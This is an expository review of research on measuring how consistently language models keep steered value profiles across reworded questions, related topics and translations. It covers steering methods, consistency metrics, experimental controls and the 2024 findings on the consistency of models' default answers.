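# Consistency of Steered Values in Language Models across Paraphrases, Topics and Languages

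## What does it mean for a steered model to answer consistently?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer moral and political questions from many points of view. A user or developer can pick one by giving the model a value profile, which describes the values or views it should answer from, such as a political position or a ranking of what matters most in life. Steering is any method of making the model answer from that profile. Researchers test the consistency of steered values by checking whether the answers still follow the profile after someone rewords a question, asks a related one or switches language.

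Suppose a user tells a model to put tradition first and then asks, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" The model answers no. The user then rephrases the question as "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?", asks whether the law should permit euthanasia, and repeats the first question in Japanese. The English wordings come from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), which put thousands of such questions to models. The instruction to put tradition first does not require the same thing each time, so four noes would not necessarily show that the model is consistent.

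### Rewording, related questions and translation

The two English questions about moral acceptability mean the same thing, so a model with a settled profile should answer them alike. Paraphrase consistency is the similarity of a model's answers to different wordings of one question. It applies only when the wordings are equivalent. When Moore and colleagues checked the English paraphrases for 657 questions on controversial topics, they removed three that subtly changed the meaning. One pair differed over whether the government *should* provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants or has a *responsibility* to offer one. A person could sensibly say yes to the first wording and no to the other.

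A steered model that answers two similar questions differently has not necessarily lost its profile, since people's answers also shift with small changes to a question. Yi, in *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia*, reports Gallup's 2024 figures on assisted dying: 71% of Americans would let a doctor end a patient's life by painless means on request, while 66% would let a doctor help a terminal patient in severe pain to "commit suicide". Yi attributes the gap to the stigma of the word "suicide", but the acts also differ, because the doctor ends the life in the first case and the patient does in the second. Adding an answer option can change the results more than changing a word. In Gallup's polling, 53% called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable and 40% morally wrong. When a survey by Pew Research Center (2026) included the option that the practice is not a moral issue, 29% chose it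 and only 34% called the practice morally acceptable.

Whether euthanasia should be legal is a separate question from whether it is right, so the model's answer must fit the profile but need not match its earlier answer. Agreement in stance across different questions about one topic is called topic consistency. Moore and colleagues expect less of it than of paraphrase consistency, because a person may object to euthanasia morally and still not want a law against it. Many people do hold split views, since 66% would legalize doctor-assisted suicide but only 53% find it morally acceptable. *Terminating a Child's Life?*, a survey of 213 people about euthanasia for children, found a strong correlation (.75) between disapproval of the practice and disapproval of the legal conditions for it, but more than 40% of the variation in one opinion was unexplained by the other.

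A single value can even support opposite answers within the topic. Rudnev and Savelkaeva (2016), in *Public Support for the Right to Euthanasia*, a working paper on 35 countries, distinguish approval of euthanasia from recognition of a right to it. They argue that someone who puts the group's interests first might reject euthanasia as an affront to the status of old people, or approve of it because it relieves the group of a burden. They expect the same person to reject the individual's right to choose it.

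For the tradition-first model, "wrong, and the law should forbid it" clearly fits. "Wrong, but the law should leave it to the patient" can also fit if the profile values personal freedom, though less than tradition. Calling euthanasia acceptable because everyone should choose their own course fits badly, since it ranks independence above tradition. Judging topic consistency in a steered model therefore requires a view of what the profile implies, whereas a paraphrase test does not.

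Cross-lingual consistency means giving similar answers to translations of the same question. Moore and colleagues base this on their expectation that bilingual people would answer a question and its translation similarly, apart from some noise from imperfect translation. They also keep the country fixed, so a question about an American controversy is still about the US when they ask it in Japanese.

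The demand for consistency weakens when the language of a question carries information that bears on the answer. A question in Japanese suggests a person in Japan, and a profile that lists only "tradition" leaves open which tradition it means. In *Public Support for the Right to Euthanasia*, the journal article that followed the working paper, Rudnev and Savelkaeva (2018) found across 37 nations that traditionally religious people give less support to a right to euthanasia. But they limit the religious argument to Christianity, Islam and Judaism, in which life is a sacred gift that only God may take back, and point out that Buddhism need not include that belief. There is therefore some reason for a model to soften its answer if it treats the question in Japanese as one about Japanese tradition. That reason disappears if the profile describes a devout Catholic in Ohio. It is often hard to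 tell whether a changed answer shows shallow steering or a sensible response to context, so researchers need evidence beyond the change itself.

### Schwartz values

"Tradition" here is one of ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which several studies of language models have used. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz treats values as goals that people find desirable across situations, that differ in importance and that guide their lives. The ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Tradition means respect for the customs and ideas of a person's culture or religion. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with those that share a motive next to each other and those that conflict on opposite sides. Tradition, conformity and security oppose self-direction and stimulation. Power and achievement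 oppose benevolence, which is care for people close to oneself, and universalism, which extends that care to everyone and to nature. Samples from 67 nations support this structure, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) later distinguished 19 narrower values. A person's value priorities also help to predict their opinions. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, those who gave more weight to tradition and conformity agreed less that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

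The link between valuing tradition and an opinion on euthanasia is less direct. In their working paper, Rudnev and Savelkaeva found more support for a right to euthanasia among people who value self-direction, but they did not include the tradition value in the analysis. Most attitudes also bear on several values at once, as Schwartz (2022) explains, and people weigh those values against each other. A person who ranks tradition first and benevolence second may also want to end a patient's suffering. So the profile makes "no" the more likely answer to the moral question, but a thoughtful "yes" is not necessarily a failure of steering.

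### Three ways to steer a model

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, used lines such as "You are Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth legendarium." Other researchers name a political party, describe a life history or list a person's earlier survey answers. According to work that Moore and colleagues cite, those earlier answers predict later ones better than a group label does. Anyone can write a persona prompt, and removing it brings back the model's default answers. The model processes the prompt along with the question and the rest of the conversation, and later text can weaken the prompt's influence.

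Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples that express the profile. This changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The developer can train the model directly on sample answers, or use a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how well they suit a person or group, and train the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After fine-tuning, the profile doesn't have to be repeated in each conversation. But the training examples cover particular topics in particular languages, and the new behaviour may not extend beyond them.

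Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text, without changing its weights. A common method uses two sets of texts, for example one that favours tradition and one that opposes it. The researcher runs the model on both sets, averages the activations at a chosen layer for each, and subtracts the opposing average from the favouring one to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model answers should shift the answer toward tradition. Scaling the vector up should shift the answer further, but scaling it up too much tends to garble the text. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly apply it to models whose weights are public.

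*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides methods for steering a model by when they act. Fine-tuning acts during training and stores the preferences in the model's parameters, while persona prompts and activation steering act as the model produces its answer.

### Steerable pluralism

Much of this steering aims at what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls steerable pluralism. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a query and one of the attributes, it produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute, meaning that the response is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. The attributes may be values, philosophical schools or the perspectives of groups with a shared culture. The paper distinguishes this aim from Overton pluralism, in which a model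 lays out all the reasonable answers, and from distributional pluralism, in which it gives each answer as often as a target population would.

They argue that models should be steerable because a model fixed to one outlook is of little use to people who do not share it, and they cite evidence that many models lean toward male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalization to a single user as forms of steerable pluralism. However, somebody must decide which attributes to allow, and broadly defined ones invite stereotypes. Kovač and colleagues add that an assistant might be harder to misuse if its values did not change on instruction.

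### Why consistency is necessary but not enough

If a model gives opposite answers to two equivalent questions, at least one answer does not come from the profile. Moore and colleagues therefore assume that consistency is a necessary condition for having a value. When the profile describes a group, however, answers can reasonably vary between runs. In Gallup's polling, 38% of Republicans called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable, so a model that answers "as a Republican" could say yes in some runs and no in others. Rewording the question should not change the share of each answer.

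Meeting the consistency condition proves much less. A model steered to put tradition first could endorse euthanasia in every wording and both languages, always on the ground that people should direct their own lives. Its answers would be perfectly consistent but would express the opposite of the intended values.

A model can also answer consistently because steering had no effect on it. Suppose its default answer to the euthanasia question is already no. When the user tells it to put tradition first, it still says no in every rewording and translation. The steering effect, which is the difference between the steered answer and the default answer to the same question, is zero, and the instruction may have done nothing. A tester could learn more by steering the same model toward self-direction and checking whether the answer changes.

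Moore and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they gave models a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory and appended the name of a value, such as "universalism", to the questions. If the names had worked as instructions, the name relevant to a question should have changed the answer more than unrelated names did, but the unrelated names had more influence. However, a value name alone gives a model very little instruction, and the study used models from the Llama 3 and GPT-4o generation, so the result does not show that fuller persona prompts fail or that newer models would respond the same way.

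Correct answers don't fully show how a model reached them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that apply organizations' decision policies, scored both the decisions and the process behind them. In one domain, models with very different process scores made decisions with similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown which of them applied the organization's values.

### Who depends on the answer

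Ordinary users set a profile once and expect it to hold, and they are the least likely to notice when it doesn't. Someone who asks a writing assistant to work from a religious outlook will usually ask each question only once and never see the answer that a different wording would have produced.

When researchers use models to simulate survey respondents, the risk is instead that the simulated answers depend on how the questions are phrased, so the survey partly measures the phrasing. Kovač and colleagues point out that questionnaires written for humans also assume that a conversation about an unrelated subject will not drastically change a person's values. They want a simulated person's values to change with the persona, but not when the conversation moves to chess or grammar.

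Developers who serve many languages may write and test a profile in English and then rely on it in all the others. Before any test can show whether the model passed, they have to decide whether its answers should vary by language and state this in the profile. A company that wants the same policy applied everywhere should count a different answer in Japanese as an error, but one that offers advice suited to local custom may want the difference.

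## How is consistency measured?

Once researchers have decided which answers should stay the same, they can measure consistency in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a tester tells two models, A and B, to put tradition first, then asks each of them whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, using four equivalent wordings. The tester has decided that a model following this instruction should answer "no". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the tester can read off how probable "no" is instead of recording a single answer. Without the instruction, the two models behave the same way.

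| Probability of "no" | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, both models | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Model A, steered | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Model B, steered | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

### Counting flipped answers

The simplest measure is the share of rewordings that change the answer. If $a_0$ is the answer to the original wording and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the answers to the rewordings, then

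$$\text{flip share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a_0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. Taking the more probable answer each time, both models say "no" to all four wordings, so both have a flip share of 0. But model B's probability of "no" drops from 0.95 to 0.60 between the first two wordings. The flip share misses this because it registers a change only when the probability crosses 0.5. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 counts in full and a move from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't count at all.

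Some studies instead set a pass mark for each question. In *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), which tested models on 239 statements about political policies, a statement passed only if the model took exactly the same stance on it and on its paraphrases. Such pass rates depend on how many paraphrases the study uses. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of flipping the answer, 5% of questions would fail with one paraphrase and 23% with five. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more distinct answers to ordinary benchmark questions with each paraphrase added, up to five. The increase was nearly the same when the paraphrases were added in reverse order, so a few bad paraphrases at the end of the list did not cause it.

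Raw agreement can also look good by accident. A model that says "yes" at random to 90% of all questions will agree with itself 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The random yes-sayer gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gets 1.

### Distance between answer probabilities

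Moore and colleagues compare whole answer distributions so that the measure uses the model's probabilities. They considered entropy, a standard measure of disorder, but when it is computed over a model's top answers, the entropy of two opposite answers is the same whether the model was certain or nearly undecided. Entropy also falls slowly as answers become more consistent. When one answer in nine disagrees with the rest, it is still about half its maximum.

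They chose a measure built on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answer options, it takes their average $M$ and asks how far each lies from it:

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_c P(c) \ln \frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$, summed over the answer options $c$. With more than two wordings, Moore and colleagues first find the centroid $C^*$, the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all of the model's answers. The inconsistency score is then the average divergence of the $n$ answers from that centroid:

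$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{JS}(C^*, P_i)$$

A score of 0 means the answer distribution was the same every time. The same formula measures consistency across translations, across related questions about a topic, and between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, using a different set of distributions for each.

The upper end of the scale needs a closer look. According to Moore and colleagues, the score "maxes out at about .46" with two answer options and at about .56 with three. The two-option limit describes a model that is certain of "yes" under half the wordings and certain of "no" under the other half. By symmetry the centroid is then (0.5, 0.5). The average of the centroid and a certain "yes" is (0.75, 0.25), which gives

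$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{0.75} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.75} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.216$$

That is less than half of the stated limit, but its square root is 0.46. With three options the divergence is 0.318 and its square root is 0.56. Using base-2 logarithms would make the divergences 0.31 and 0.46, which don't fit the two limits either. The reported scores therefore appear to be square roots of divergences, usually called Jensen-Shannon distances. The paper's appendix doesn't confirm this, since it gives the formulas without a root and says that for two distributions the score is exactly half the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two opposite, certain answers, the ordinary divergence is 0.69 and its root is 0.83. Halving these gives 0.35 and 0.42, neither of which is 0.46.

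Taking the square root affects how large an inconsistency looks. On the distance scale, model A scores about 0.01 and model B about 0.12, a quarter of the maximum. On the divergence scale, B's score would be only 7% of the maximum. The choice of scale will seldom change which of two models is rated more consistent, but it will change percentage comparisons. A score that is 60% higher as a distance is roughly two and a half times as high as a divergence.

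The measure can mislead in two ways. It compares distributions across wordings, so a model that always gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each gets a perfect score of 0, although asking it twice would often produce different answers. It also needs probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose. If the tester has only the answers, each one counts as a probability of 0 or 1, and a model that leans slightly towards "no" can appear to move from one extreme to the other.

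Open-ended answers add another source of error because a person or model has to judge which stance each answer takes. Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 for this and found that it agreed substantially with two other models, with a median kappa of about 0.7. But a language model's judgments can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models used as judges, found that paraphrasing the instructions lowered agreement by more than random variation did.

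### The steering effect

By every measure so far, model A is at least as good as model B. It is also almost unsteered. For each question $q$, the steering effect is the change in the probability of the answer that the profile calls for:

$$e(q) = p_{\text{steered}}(q) - p_{\text{default}}(q)$$

Model A's effect is 0.02 under every wording. Model B's effects are 0.25, −0.12, 0.22 and 0.05, an average of 0.10. Steering moved B five times as far as A on average, but under the second wording it moved B away from the profile. B's effects also vary more (a standard deviation of 0.15) than their average size. A user who wants a tradition-first assistant is badly served by both, and a consistency score alone would recommend A. A test of steered values should therefore report consistency together with the steering effect, and give the share of questions on which steering backfires:

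$$\text{backfire share} = \text{share of questions with } e(q) < 0$$

The backfire share is 0 for A and one in four for B. As A shows, a share of 0 doesn't mean that steering worked, so the size of the effect has to be reported with it.

The effect must be measured by the change in the probability of the profile's answer. Moore and colleagues instead use the answer that the model prefers once the value is in the prompt. Suppose the profile's answer is "no", and a prompt to put tradition first lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.30. The steered model now prefers "yes", whose probability has risen from 0.40 to 0.70, so their formula gives +0.30. This is a fair measure of how much the prompt influenced the model, which is what they wanted to compare across values, but it counts a push in the wrong direction as positive. Measuring against the profile's answer avoids this problem but requires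 knowing that answer. If a profile permits both answers, it is impossible to tell whether steering backfired.

Research on activation steering mostly measures the effect in log odds. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, takes the logit of the answer that matches the target behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't:

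$$m(q) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-) = \ln \frac{p(y^+)}{p(y^-)}, \qquad \Delta m(q) = m_{\text{steered}}(q) - m(q)$$

One question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. If the target behaviour is a preference for immediate rewards, $y^+$ is the answer that takes the 10 dollars. A positive $\Delta m$ means the steering vector made the model more likely to choose that answer. Braun measures the share of questions on which $\Delta m$ is negative.

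Probabilities and log odds always give the same result on whether steering backfired, but not on how strong it was. A rise from 0.50 to 0.54 and a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 both add 0.04 to the probability, but the second is about ten times as large in log odds. Log odds suit questions on which the default is already close to the profile, because the probability has little room left to rise. The probability is easier to interpret for a user who will see one answer.

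Steering can move answers in the intended direction on average while moving many individual answers the opposite way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied steering vectors at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the resulting log odds. The slope measures how much the log odds change per unit of steering. Across 40 sets of questions put to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, the slope varied widely from question to question. In several sets it was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that steering backfired on them. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to produce a share near one half, because it would push each answer up or down by chance. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors for those sets may have captured incidental features of the prompts.

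Researchers can also compare two steering prompts with each other instead of comparing one with the default. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare two persona prompts that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a higher or lower tolerance for risk, and measure the change in log odds between them. Adding any text about a person may change a model's answers, but both prompts add such text, so the comparison largely removes that effect. However, it does not show which persona moved the model away from its default answers and which left them unchanged.

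### Test-retest reliability

When a tester steers a model towards many different people, the differences between those people can enter the measure itself. Psychologists and pollsters ask the same respondents the same question twice and correlate the two sets of answers. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, apply this to simulated survey respondents. They don't need to ask twice, because they can compute the expected correlation from the answer probabilities:

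$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{average variance within a person}}$$

The variance between people is the variance of their average answers. The variance within a person measures how much that person's answers would vary if the person were asked repeatedly. The sum of the two is the total variance of the answers.

If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, and one simulated person says yes with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, their average answers each lie 0.4 from the common mean of 0.5. The variance between them is therefore 0.4² = 0.16. A person who says yes with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for both, so the reliability is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the variance between the two people is 0.04, the variance within each is 0.21, and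 the reliability drops to 0.16. Each person's more probable answer is the same in both cases, so a flip count based on it would show no difference. Asked twice, the people in the first pair would repeat their answer 82% of the time and those in the second pair 58%.

Low reliability also distorts other results, because random answering pulls every correlation between questions towards zero. If people's true opinions on two issues correlate at 0.5, the simulated answers will correlate at 0.32 when both questions have a reliability of 0.64, and at 0.08 when both have a reliability of 0.16. A researcher who finds weak correlations might conclude that the simulated public holds varied and independent views when its members are only answering at random. Bang and colleagues therefore compare methods of writing personas at the same level of reliability.

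A model that ignores its persona prompts gets a reliability of 0, however steady its answers, because the simulated people do not differ. Such a model can still score well on paraphrase consistency. However, reliability depends on who is in the sample. Two people who both say yes with probability 0.9 are as steady as the first pair above, but their reliability is also 0. A sample of only conservatives will tend to score lower than a mixed one, and exaggerating the gap between left and right will raise the score. Reliability also doesn't measure whether the opinions are assigned to the right people. If the model swapped the answers of the liberal and the conservative in the first pair, the reliability would still be 0.64.

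### Stability of value rankings

A value profile usually ranks several values, and a character's ranking can change without any single answer flipping. To measure such changes, Kovač and colleagues borrowed two measures from psychology. They had a model play a character, held a short conversation with it on one of five topics, such as chess or jokes, and then gave it a 40-item questionnaire that yields a score for each of the ten Schwartz values. Here $s_{ivc}$ is the score of character $i$ on value $v$ after conversation $c$.

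Rank-order stability looks at one value across many people. If Gandalf values tradition more than another character does after a conversation about chess, does he still do so after one about jokes? For a single value it is the average, over all pairs of conversations, of the correlation between the two orderings of people:

$$R_v = \text{average over pairs } (c, c') \text{ of } \operatorname{corr}_i(s_{ivc},\, s_{ivc'})$$

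Kovač and colleagues average the result over the ten values. Ipsative stability looks at one person across many values. Does Gandalf rank tradition above benevolence in both conversations? The correlation then runs over values instead of people:

$$I_i = \text{average over pairs } (c, c') \text{ of } \operatorname{corr}_v(s_{ivc},\, s_{ivc'})$$

Both correlations compare rankings, so they ignore changes in the overall level of the scores. If three characters score 5, 4 and 3 on tradition in one conversation and 3, 2 and 1 in the next, rank-order stability is perfect even though each score fell by two points.

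They also give no special weight to the value that the profile names. Spearman's rank correlation, a common choice for comparing orders, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is how many places an item has moved and $n$ is the number of items. If tradition falls from first place to second among ten values and its neighbour moves up, the correlation is still 0.99. For a profile that says "put tradition first", that small change is exactly the failure that matters.

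Like the flip share and the Jensen-Shannon score, ipsative stability also fails to show whether the model has taken on its assigned character. If the model always answers from its own default ranking, every character will have a perfectly stable profile. The measure can also be applied to a model without a persona, as Kovač and colleagues do. High rank-order stability, by contrast, requires the characters to differ, because if their scores were nearly identical, small random variations would decide their order.

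A shared component can inflate other similarity scores too. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much training had multiplied the effect of each persona attribute in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then checked whether the multipliers stayed the same under a different prompt wording. The correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99 when they kept the overall average in, but 0.15 to 0.63 when they subtracted it. For example, multipliers of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 would look nearly identical to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, although the attribute with the largest multiplier in the first set has the smallest in the second. Zhou and colleagues put more trust in a test that fits the multipliers on one set of questions and checks how well they predict the persona effects on new ones.

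### Controls

Whichever measure a study uses, something other than the steered values can move the answers, and a sound test has to rule it out.

Most chatbots pick their words partly by chance, so measuring consistency starts with repeating an identical prompt and treating the disagreement among the answers as a noise floor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for eight unsteered models with a survey about their outlook on the world. Two runs of the same model selected different options 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. The noise floor ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A disagreement of 15% between two wordings of a prompt would therefore be three times the noise floor for Claude Opus 5 but below it for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

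For yes-or-no questions the calculation is simple. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of "no" under two wordings. If the tester draws one answer for each, then on average

$$\text{disagreement between wordings} - \text{disagreement between repeats} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

where the second term is the average for the two wordings. Under its first two wordings, model B says "no" with probabilities 0.95 and 0.60. Sampled answers to the two would disagree 41% of the time, but identical repeats would already disagree 29% of the time, and the rewording accounts for only 12 percentage points.

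*JudgeSense* uses the same kind of comparison and points out that, once the tester has subtracted the noise, a noisier model looks less sensitive to wording. This happens because randomness pulls both probabilities towards 0.5 and shrinks the gap between them. If B's answers became random enough to bring its probabilities to 0.75 and 0.55, the measured effect of rewording would fall from 12 points to 4. A small effect is therefore weak evidence of consistency when the noise floor is high.

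The steering effect also needs to be compared with a baseline, since almost any change to a prompt will shift the answers a little. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a harmless paraphrase as a control. It measures what fraction of the tokens the real change affects, then has a language model paraphrase the original prompt while changing a similar fraction, because the authors expect larger edits to cause larger shifts. Another control is to add irrelevant text in the same form as the profile. Bang and colleagues gave simulated people hobbies and daily routines instead of political leanings, to check that longer prompts alone did not explain their results.

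Testers also have to check that the wordings are equivalent, and different checks of the same material can give different results. Moore and colleagues rejected almost none of their English paraphrases. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) later reused part of the same question set, but excluded paraphrases that made any change on a list written before any model had answered. It dropped those that replaced "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary", and kept 89 of 108 pairs. This screen may be too strict, because it followed fixed rules and nobody asked people whether the dropped pairs differed in meaning. Replacing "citizens" with "everyone" does change the meaning, though, since a right that belongs to citizens differs from one that belongs to everyone.

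For German, Chinese and Japanese, Moore and colleagues asked bilingual annotators whether all the paraphrases of a question asked the same thing. The annotators said yes for 389 of 562 questions (69%), which leaves nearly a third in doubt. The check compared paraphrases only within each language, so it doesn't show that a Japanese question matches its English original.

*Beyond prompt brittleness* tested negated and opposite statements alongside paraphrases, because paraphrases that keep the direction of a question can't expose a model that agrees with everything. Such a model will answer yes to every wording of "Should euthanasia be legal?" but also to "Should euthanasia remain illegal?"

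Models can favour an answer for its position in the list, so testers shuffle the options, but shuffling alone does not solve the problem for steering. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer appeared as "A" or "B", and their vectors still worked better for one position, which differed between sets of questions. With random order, this bias adds unexplained variation between questions, some of which will look like backfiring. A tester can ask every question in both orders and average the two effects, or at least report the effect separately for each position.

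Measured consistency also depends on whether the questions share a conversation. If a model is given all the wordings in one conversation, it can repeat its earlier answer and look more consistent than it would to users who each ask once. Kovač and colleagues added each questionnaire item to the end of a separate copy of the same conversation, so that no answer could influence another.

A consistency score also needs a human baseline, because people don't answer perfectly consistently either. *Beyond prompt brittleness* uses a random baseline for the bottom of the scale and, for the top, six students who answered 50 statements along with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite of each. Bang and colleagues used a survey in which most respondents answered the same questions again ten days later. In 8.1% of cases, the second answer fell on the other side of the answer scale's midpoint, so a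 simulated public whose answers never change would be too stable.

Some of that change comes from people really changing their minds, perhaps after reading the news, so Bang and colleagues treat the human figure as a lower bound on how reliably people answer. A longer gap leaves more time for this. For another of their surveys, the only available human figures came from interviews two years apart, and a model will look more reliable against those than against a ten-day retest.

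Moore and colleagues' human baseline is biased in both directions. Their 81 participants for paraphrase consistency answered all the wordings of a question in one sitting, and the whole task took a median of two and a half minutes. This makes people look more consistent, because they could easily remember their earlier answers, while the models answered each wording without access to their previous ones. But the participants could only say yes or no, while the researchers had probabilities for the models. An undecided person who says yes once and no once gets the worst possible score, while an equally undecided model gets a perfect one. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate human inconsistency for this reason, and the gap between people and models narrows when they use entropy instead. They have no human baseline for consistency across translations because they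 found it difficult to recruit people who speak several of the languages.

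## How consistent are models before anyone steers them?

A steered model that changes its answer when a question is reworded might have done the same without steering, so testers need to know how consistent the model's default answers are. In 2024, two research groups published findings on the consistency of default answers that seemed to contradict each other.

### The dispute of 2024

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier papers that used the test on language models pressed them to pick an option. Without that pressure, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the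 most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one for only 76% of the propositions. In most of the invalid answers, the model said that an AI has no personal opinions, and in many it then set out the arguments on both sides.

The researchers next gave Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 the propositions with ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". For each model, the two most distant results were further apart on the test's political map than Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

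These totals count a proposition as contradictory if any of the ten wordings produced the opposite answer. If every rewording were equally likely to flip the answer, independently of the others, a chance of about 3% per rewording would produce Mistral's total and 5% would produce GPT-3.5's. But the contradictions clustered on certain propositions, so the models were consistent on many and much less consistent on a few.

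The answers changed again when the models wrote freely, for example in an opinion piece. The majority answer went from agreement in the multiple-choice test to disagreement in free text on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. No proposition shifted the other way, so the change looks more like an effect of the format than random variation. Wright, Arora and colleagues also treat a model's stance as highly dependent on the prompt, so in *LLM Tropes* they analysed 156,000 responses to the same 62 propositions.

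Moore and colleagues used a larger set of questions and found models more consistent. They asked over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. GPT-4 wrote or translated most of the questions. These totals count every rewording and translation. Without the translations, there are 180 topics and about 760 distinct questions, each in five wordings. They also recruited 165 people in the United States; 84 answered related questions on a topic, and 81 answered rewordings of the same question.

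Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the people, or more so. Topic consistency was scored with a Jensen-Shannon measure, on which 0 is perfect and about 0.46 is the worst score. People averaged 0.29, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19. But people had to answer yes or no, which probably made them look less consistent than they are, so the comparison better supports the claim that large models are roughly as consistent as people than the claim that they are more consistent.

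The two results are compatible. Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on one small model and one from the GPT-3.5 generation, and they counted any contradiction among ten answers. Moore and colleagues mostly tested larger models and averaged the distances between answers, so a single odd answer had little effect. They also reworded the question itself, whereas Röttger and colleagues reworded the request for an opinion and added a threat that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. Röttger and colleagues called the models' instability much more extreme than people's, but they tested no people. They thought it plausible that better-trained models would be steadier.

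Both groups found that consistency depends on format. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, the models were generally somewhat less consistent when they wrote arguments than when they chose an option. Yi, a Chinese model, was 27% more topic-consistent in multiple choice, and a Japanese model from StabilityAI was 57% more so, but Llama 2 was more topic-consistent when it wrote arguments. Adding an option to abstain changed little.

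### Consistency without a view

Base models, the versions before developers fine-tune them to act as assistants, were generally more consistent than their chat versions. Llama 3's base model had a mean topic inconsistency of only 0.12, and its scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 across topics, compared with 0 to 0.45 for the chat model and 0 to 0.44 for people. However, Llama 3's chat model was more consistent than its base model when the questions were only reworded.

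A model that is undecided on every question also gets a low (good) score on this measure, so the base model's score isn't enough to conclude that fine-tuning damages consistent values. *Beyond prompt brittleness*, which required a clear leaning across repeated answers, left base models out of its results because none of them produced any reliable answers. Indecision is therefore a plausible reason for the base model's low score here, though those models were older than Llama 3, so this doesn't settle the matter.

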